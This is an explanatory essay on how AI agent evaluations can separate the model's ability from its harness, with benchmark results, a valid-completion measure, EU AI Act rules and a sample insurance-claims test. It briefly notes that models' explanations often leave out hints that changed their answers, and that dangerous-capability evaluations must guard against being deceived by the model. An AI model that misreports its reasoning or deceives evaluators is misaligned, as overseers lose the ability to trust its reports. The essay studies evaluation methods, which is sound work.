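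Ge and colleagues tested the method on agents whose model and harness each appeared in its data, but never together. On SWE-bench Verified, it gave a randomly chosen success a higher chance than a randomly chosen failure 93.0% of the time. The figure was 85.2% for a method that used only how often other agents had solved each task, and 94.9% for one given all the results. Adding the model's ability to the harness's is therefore a good approximation.

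The measure is less good at settling whether models and harnesses interact. A method can score well by separating easy tasks from hard ones and GPT-3.5 from the latest models, and a reversal between two similar agents barely affects the score. Starace tested for interaction directly, on the same kind of scale, and found that the effect of the harness differed between models by more than chance would explain. Different tools in ReAct may account for some of this, but the result makes strict additivity doubtful. Ge and colleagues also expect their assumption to hold less well as companies train models with particular harnesses.

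The estimates are also limited because 46 of the 72 harnesses occur only once in the data, so the method cannot distinguish a good harness from one that happened to suit its only model. Harnesses that appear once, with a strong model, tend to get high scores. Claude Code's low score has better support, because Opus 4.5 did better in several other harnesses on the one benchmark that included both.

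Zhang and colleagues name this method as an outside test of their claim. If harness abilities consistently varied less than model abilities, that would count against the claim. Across all the data, harnesses do vary less, spanning 4.4 units, while models span 8.7, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the 15 best models span only 2.0 units, while the harnesses span 2.6 even without one very poor outlier. The same estimates can therefore support either side, depending on which models we include.

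### Whether better models need less harness

If a harness mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, its contribution should shrink as models improve, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands, an elaborate harness, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. A stronger model leaves fewer failures to repair, but that doesn't fully explain the smaller gap, because the proportion repaired also fell. OpenHands had 29% fewer failures than mini-SWE-agent with the older model and 16% fewer with the newer one.

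In experiments by Hu and colleagues in September 2026, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro fell from 6 percentage points with the weakest of five Qwen models to 2.7 with the strongest. On 300 tasks, the lead shrank from 18 tasks to 8, which could be due to chance. With DeepSeek's models, the lead was small for the weakest model, larger for the middle ones and small again for the strongest. Hu and colleagues suggest that an elaborate harness can help less when a model is too weak to use it or strong enough not to need it.

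Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest repair tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, scored within one task of its usual Claude Code result when they removed the file-editing tools, removed the command line, or used a version of Claude Code from a year earlier.

The pattern reverses on more open-ended work. On ProgramBench, an agent runs a finished program to study it, then writes one that behaves the same way. Hu and colleagues found that only the newest models gained consistently from OpenCode. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code. In one task, mini-SWE-agent ran 133 small experiments on the original program, and its version passed 25% of the tests. In a harness with specialised helper agents and better file tools, the agent ran 43 experiments and passed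 68%. Weak models may be unable to use such helpers and tools effectively.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. After he removed the faulty runs, this was true of the three Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for the weakest model, 13 for the middle one and 3 for the strongest. On the harder questions, the strongest model had the largest gap. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models, also depended heavily on its harness in the puzzle games, gaining at least 36 points when the harness preserved more of its earlier work.

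Starace ran models with private reasoning switched off, as did Hu and colleagues. This could exaggerate the value of a harness that makes a model plan or check. When Liu and Han switched it off for one Qwen model, the model's score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose slightly in the other two harnesses, which moved mini-SWE-agent from first place to last. The difference is about five tasks with a single model, so it is only a hint. Repeating the ProgramBench experiment with reasoning switched on would be a better test.

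Zhang and colleagues also argue from industry practice that stronger models benefit from a harness. They point out that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved but did not remove the harness. This is weak evidence, because companies can add features that do little. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, which found that token use nearly doubled with no significant gain in score for a fixed model.

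The results are most likely mixed because harnesses do different kinds of work. Some of it compensates for the model's mistakes, such as repairing a badly written tool call, and a better model makes fewer of those mistakes. Other work gives the model information it cannot supply for itself, such as a test result or the contents of a contact log, and even a better model still needs that. Features meant to help can also hurt performance. When Hu and colleagues added software that shortened the history, the two strongest models in their study used less than half as many input tokens on ProgramBench, but their scores fell by 4 to 5 points because the models lost details they still needed.

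## How evaluations can separate the model from the system

An agent's score depends on its harness as well as its model, so an evaluation has to start from what somebody wants to know. A shop choosing a model for its refund agent wants to compare the candidates under equal conditions. A government worried about cyberattacks wants to know the most that a model could do in skilled hands. The customer with the cracked coffee machine cares how the finished agent performs, with its search tool, its €100 limit and its supervisor. These questions need different tests:

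| Question | Test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How do models compare under equal conditions? | Run every model in the same harness | The harness may suit one model better than another |
| What can a model do at its best? | Try many harnesses, prompts and settings and keep the best score | A low score may mean that the search stopped too early |
| How well does a deployed system work? | Test the complete product on realistic cases | The result doesn't show which part to credit or blame |

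In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues complain that people use the same benchmark number to rank models, track the field's progress and choose products. They argue only the last use is well defined, because the number describes a particular agent.

### One harness for every model

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter post from December 2025, recommends using a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent to compare models. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Comparing two models in different harnesses could therefore easily rank the weaker one higher.

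Keeping everything else equal is harder than it seems. GPQA-Diamond is a simple test of 198 multiple-choice questions, but popular programs for running it word the instructions differently and have default temperatures from 0 to 1. These choices had little effect when Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with one of OpenAI's open models. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and with 198 questions, a score in that range has a standard error of about 3 points.

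Some companies that run open models for customers caused more problems by cutting answers short, returning nothing or turning requests away. In one case the setting for reasoning effort didn't reach the model correctly, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally doesn't do for its published scores. But a team with less time to investigate could report such errors as a weakness of the model.

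The result of even an equal comparison applies only to the harness used. In October 2026, a different Zhang and colleagues, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reported results for four models in four harnesses. On 45 hard repair tasks, MiniMax M3 beat DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview by 31 points in OpenCode but trailed it by 6 in Codex. The 6-point deficit could be due to chance, but the loss of the 31-point lead is very unlikely to be. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model, which might seem fairer, encourages developers to tune the harness to the benchmark. A better remedy is to repeat the comparison in a second shared harness and check whether the models rank in the same order.

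### The best score anyone can find

Elicitation is the work of finding prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do. When a developer announces a score after such a search, it is roughly the best result from any system the developer tried:

$$\text{reported score}(m) \approx \max_{s \in S(m)} \text{score}(s)$$

Here $m$ is the model and $S(m)$ is the set of systems that the rules allow. A test of mental arithmetic, for example, would mean little if the rules allowed systems with calculators.

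Evaluators can underestimate a model because they can't try every system that could be built around it. If the model succeeds at a task, they know it can do the task with that system's help. If it fails, it might still have succeeded with a better system. Outside evaluators often have less time and access than the developer, so they are more likely to miss an ability.

Searching for the best prompt can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 100 tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each task with any of the prompts. The best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, by luck. Testing the winning prompt on new tasks would reveal this.

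A best score can also be much higher than a typical one. In the Shanghai study, MiniMax M3 in OpenCode solved 82% of the hard repair tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 63% in an average attempt. An attacker may need only one success, but the shop needs to look at the average.

Developers also choose which results to publicise. Baack et al. (2026) describe the benchmarks in launch announcements as a curated subset that highlights a model's strengths and probably leaves out some of what the developer tested.

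### The finished product

A test of the whole system should include the people in it. Suppose the shop's agent requests 1,000 refunds above €100, of which 100 are mistakes, and the supervisor stops 70 of the mistaken ones. The shop then pays 30 refunds that it shouldn't. If she later starts approving every request without reading it, the shop pays all 100 mistaken refunds, and a test of the model alone would miss the increase.

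But the shop couldn't tell from the number of wrong refunds whether to replace the model, repair the search tool or talk to the supervisor. The result also goes out of date when any part of the system changes. Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do, but notes that this makes results harder to reproduce.

### Whether anyone can test a model alone

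All three tests run a system. Even asking a single question requires a prompt and a program that turns the model's probabilities into text. Some people conclude that every evaluation of a model is an evaluation of a system.

Researchers can come close to testing the model alone by reading its probabilities directly. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experiment on grammar by Hu and Frank, who asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and also compared the probabilities the models assigned to each sentence. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did. Comparing probabilities needs no sampling program, but somebody still has to choose the sentences, and the method would be hard to apply to a job that takes hours and depends on tools.

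The objection is correct, but it doesn't rule out comparisons. Nobody can measure a tyre's grip without a car and a road, yet an engineer can compare two tyres on the same car. *Stop Comparing* similarly accepts that companies deploy a model and harness together, but says that anyone who ranks models still has to isolate the model's contribution. The objection does rule out giving a model's score without describing the system that produced it.

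### A card for the harness

To make such descriptions routine, Zhang and colleagues propose a Harness Card with seven layers. Here is how the shop might fill one in, with some details invented:

| Layer | What it covers | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, with what limits | Shop's server, at most 20 steps |
| Tool | Tools and error messages | Order lookup, contact search, refunds |
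| Context | Length limit, summaries, memory | Resends the full history at every step |
| Scheduling | The loop, retries, when to stop | Stops at a message without a tool call |
| Observability | Logs and other records | Saves every step |
| Verification | Checks on the output | Checks that the order number exists |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | Supervisor approves refunds above €100 |

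For the most elaborate harness in the paper's own experiment, the card lists a limit of 50 steps, a 32,000-token context and up to three attempts when a tool fails.

The card makes it easier to repeat a test and to spot differences between two harnesses. But it has no fields for the temperature or the company that runs the model, although Epoch AI found that the company can matter a great deal. The card can also omit the detail that decides a case. For example, the entry "Contact search" doesn't show whether the search returns chats without saved text, and the customer's refund depended on whether it did.

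The proposal also includes a crossed experiment, because disclosure alone doesn't measure anything. The smallest valid version runs each of two models in each of two harnesses, with the same tasks, task order, evaluation script, model settings and stopping rules. The harnesses should differ in a way that is likely to matter, such as how they shorten the history. Like larger versions, this one needs repeated runs before anyone can say that a harness suits one model better than another.

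### Failing a task and failing to hand it in

An agent can get a score of zero because it solved the problem wrongly or because it crashed before submitting a correct solution. The Shanghai study separates these with a Valid Completion Rate (VCR):

$$\text{VCR} = \frac{\text{runs that end normally and leave a result the evaluator can score}}{\text{all runs}}$$

A valid run can still have the wrong result, as when the refund agent ends politely without paying a customer who deserves a refund. If the agent pays her and then crashes, the run is invalid even though the agent has done the important part of the job.

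The researchers ran DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in the harnesses DeepAgents, OpenCode, Pi and Codex. They used six benchmarks, though they left DeepSeek out of two that required images, and ran every task four times. An adapter gave every harness the same permissions and limits but left each one's prompts and working methods in place. They collected 52,168 runs in total, including those with two further systems and some harder conditions.

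Valid completion and success often came apart. The clearest case is Kimi on ClawMark, a set of office jobs that extend over several simulated days:

| Harness | VCR | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100% | 12.0 |
| Pi | 99.3% | 11.9 |
| OpenCode | 88.0% | 70.4 |
| DeepAgents | 53.3% | 58.7 |

The agents could earn points in invalid runs because the evaluator scored whatever they had done when time ran out. Nearly a third of the DeepAgents score came from such runs. In Codex and Pi, Kimi finished almost every time but did little of the work. One possible reason is that Kimi's reasoning sometimes included a plan to act, but its response contained no action. This happened in 40.5% of Pi runs and 6.75% of Codex runs. But those runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others in the same harness, so the missing actions explain very little of the low scores.

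MiniMax had the opposite problem on AgentSkillOS, where agents have to produce finished files. In Codex it averaged 36 points overall but about 95 in its valid runs, which made up just over a third of the total. It may have finished only the easier tasks, but it scored between 80 and 93 in the other three harnesses, so the 36 probably reflects failures to finish or hand in work more than an inability to do it.

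VCR is worth checking first when a score is surprisingly low, but a high VCR is weak evidence of ability. DeepSeek's average VCR stayed between 91% and 94% in all four harnesses, while its score on one benchmark ranged from 21% to 51%.

### Fair comparisons with people

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is an underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. Performance can understate competence, as when a student who knows the subject panics in an exam, or overstate it, as when a student cheats. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers apply this distinction to infants and animals but usually neglect it when they compare machines with people.

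Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they seem to expect objects to fall. They may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. A fairer test can also be evidence of a real difference in ability. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one sign language. He learned some words but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn grammar, not just the ability to speak.

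Firestone draws on studies of image recognition for three ways to make comparisons fairer:

- **Limit the machine as people are limited.** Researchers made image classifiers view pictures through a model of the human eye. Altered pictures that fooled these classifiers also fooled people who saw them briefly.
- **Limit people as the machine is limited.** A classifier labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". When people had to pick from the same kind of labels, they agreed with classifiers more often than chance would predict.
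- **Adapt the task to each.** People recognise objects in small fragments of a picture until the fragments reach a critical size, then suddenly fail. Classifiers seemed to lack this sharp drop, but they showed it when researchers used fragments chosen for classifiers.

Millière and Rathkopf apply the distinction to language models and identify three kinds of obstacle that can hide an ability. The task may require something besides the ability being tested, such as an explicit judgement about grammar. The model may be unable to do enough computation, as when it must answer without a chain of thought. Or one process in the network may interfere with another, as when memorised sums disrupt a general method of addition.

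Unequal preparation can have the same effect. In one study, people beat models at complicated nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got no examples. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

People could excuse any failure by saying the model lacked the right tools. Models that did well on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. The models' defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without running code. That may be right, but it needs testing. For instance, researchers could print a number beside each letter, which would remove most of the counting but keep the analogy. If the models still failed, trouble with counting would no longer explain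 the failure.

Help can also do the work that the test is meant to measure. Whether it does depends on the ability being tested. The shop should put the contact log in the context if it wants to know whether a model can weigh evidence, but the model has to find the log itself if the shop wants to know whether it can investigate a complaint.

Unfair comparisons can also favour people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Evaluators can avoid this by giving real people the same test instead of assuming they would pass.

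### Checking how the agent reached its answer

Even under fair conditions, a correct decision doesn't show that the judgement behind it was sound. If 90 out of 100 complaints deserve a refund, a program that approves every refund scores 90%. Adding more ordinary complaints to the test wouldn't reveal the flaw, because good and bad methods give the same answer on most of them.

Matched pairs work better because they expose an agent that ignores a relevant fact. Suppose two complaints differ only in when the customer opened her chat: 7 March, before the refund deadline, or 7 April, after it. The shop wants a refund in the first case and a refusal in the second. An agent that ignores the date gives the same verdict in both. Over many such pairs, it gets 50% of the individual complaints right, which might pass for partial ability, but it never gets both complaints in a pair right.

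Other changes test other parts of judgement. Changing the customer's name shouldn't affect the verdict. If the contact log is missing, the agent should ask for it or pass the case to a person. These tests give better evidence than the model's explanation, because models often leave out hints that changed their answers. But the tests cover only the details that somebody thought to change.

The agent's records can help locate a failure. *Stop Comparing* proposes a measure called Context Retention, the share of relevant files, tests and constraints that are in the context at each step. If a file never reached the context, the model didn't ignore it. A related measure, Recovery Rate, is how often an agent recovers from an error within a set number of steps. The paper's own experiment doesn't measure either.

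Researchers can also look inside the network, which Millière and Rathkopf consider the most direct way to find out whether an obstacle caused a failure. They warn that a feature researchers can detect in a network may have little effect on its answers, so it's worth altering the feature to see whether the answer changes.

A sound process doesn't have to be a human one. Millière and Rathkopf say that a model can add if its method works for new numbers, even if the method is unusual. A table of memorised sums wouldn't count, because it couldn't handle a sum it didn't contain. By the same standard, an agent handling refunds reasons soundly if it follows the relevant facts in cases it hasn't seen, even if no clerk would think that way.

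### Models and systems in EU law

The European Union's AI Act defines models and systems separately. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many different systems. The Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. By these definitions, the shop's agent in the refund case is a system, and the model is one of its components.

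The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose models a way to meet the Act's requirements. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk" (possible large-scale harm), not to AI systems. Under the transparency chapter, developers document their models for companies that want to build them into systems (European Commission, 2025). The Code is optional, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and developers can show compliance in other ways. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and enforcement is due to start a year later.

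Although the safety chapter is about models, the evaluations it requires depend heavily on harnesses. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the requirements. Developers who sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and reduce the risk of missing an ability or being deceived by the model. They can adapt the computing allowance, scaffolding, tools, prompts and further training. Their elicitation effort must match what potential misusers could do, as well as the model's expected use.

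This is mainly a best-case test, which makes sense for severe risks because a developer can't know which harness an attacker will build. But the shop can learn little from it about whether its agent treats customers fairly, so the shop has to test that itself.

### A test for insurance claims

Suppose a company tells an insurer that a model judges claims as well as adjusters, the people who examine claims and recommend what the insurer should pay. This statement is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which claims, which adjusters or what harness. A testable version could be a statement such as "Given the same files and tools as experienced adjusters, this version of the model agrees with an expert panel on water damage claims at a rate no more than 5 percentage points below theirs."

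The insurer could choose 400 claims that it closed after the model's training ended and never published. The policy should settle the answer in half of them and leave room for judgement in the rest, for example over whether a slow leak behind a wall counts as "sudden" damage. The insurer should report the two halves separately, because a model could do well overall just by applying clear rules.

To set the standard, three senior adjusters who don't otherwise take part should decide each claim independently, before they see any other answers. If they split two to one, the insurer should keep both answers and give partial credit for the minority one. Past payments would be a poor standard because they include adjusters' mistakes.

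Forty other adjusters could each decide 20 claims, with two of them reading every file, to show how often adjusters agree. They and the model should get the same guidance, worked examples and search tools, and neither should be able to phone the claimant. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) stress in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that accurate statements about an algorithm's success depend on rigorous comparisons like this one. Without phone calls, though, the comparison would test how well they weigh a file rather than how well they investigate a claim.

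The insurer can then run all three kinds of test:

| Test | What the insurer compares |
|---|---|
| Equal conditions | The adjusters with the model and one rival model, each in two harnesses, with three runs per claim |
| Best case | The model before and after engineers improve its harness on 100 separate claims |
| Finished product | The product and its human reviewer with adjusters working in their usual way, phone calls included |

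The insurer should record whether each run ended validly. It should also record whether any mistake denied a valid claim or paid an invalid one, because two equally accurate systems could treat customers very differently.

To check the process, it could make altered versions of 100 of the claims that need judgement. Some would change a decisive fact, such as whether the leak began before the policy did. Others would change only the claimant's name, or remove the plumber's report. Adjusters should take this part too, but no adjuster should see both versions of a claim, because they would remember the first. The model can read both in separate runs if its harness saves no notes between them.

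The size of the test matters because the insurer wants to show that two scores are close. Suppose one run of the model and one adjuster per claim have equal scores overall, but on 20% of the claims one is right and the other is wrong. With 400 claims, the 95% range for the difference is about 4.4 points either way, just enough to rule out a 5-point shortfall. With 100 claims it is about 9 points either way, so the model could be clearly worse even if the scores were equal. The 200 claims that need judgement give a range of about 6 points either way, so the insurer would need roughly 400 of those to support a conclusion about judgement itself. Differences between adjusters would widen these ranges further.

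| Result | What the insurer could conclude |
|---|---|
| The model matches adjusters in both harnesses and on the altered claims | The evidence supports the statement for this kind of claim |
| It matches them in only one harness | That agent does as well as adjusters; the other harness may lack something the model needs |
| It matches them overall but fails on the altered claims | Its decisions agree on ordinary claims, but its method is unsound |
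| It scores badly and few runs end validly | Repair the harness and test again before judging the model |
| Only the product with its reviewer matches adjusters | The statement is true of the system, not of the model |

In the last case the insurer might still have good reason to buy the product, but it would have to keep the reviewer and give her enough time to read the files.
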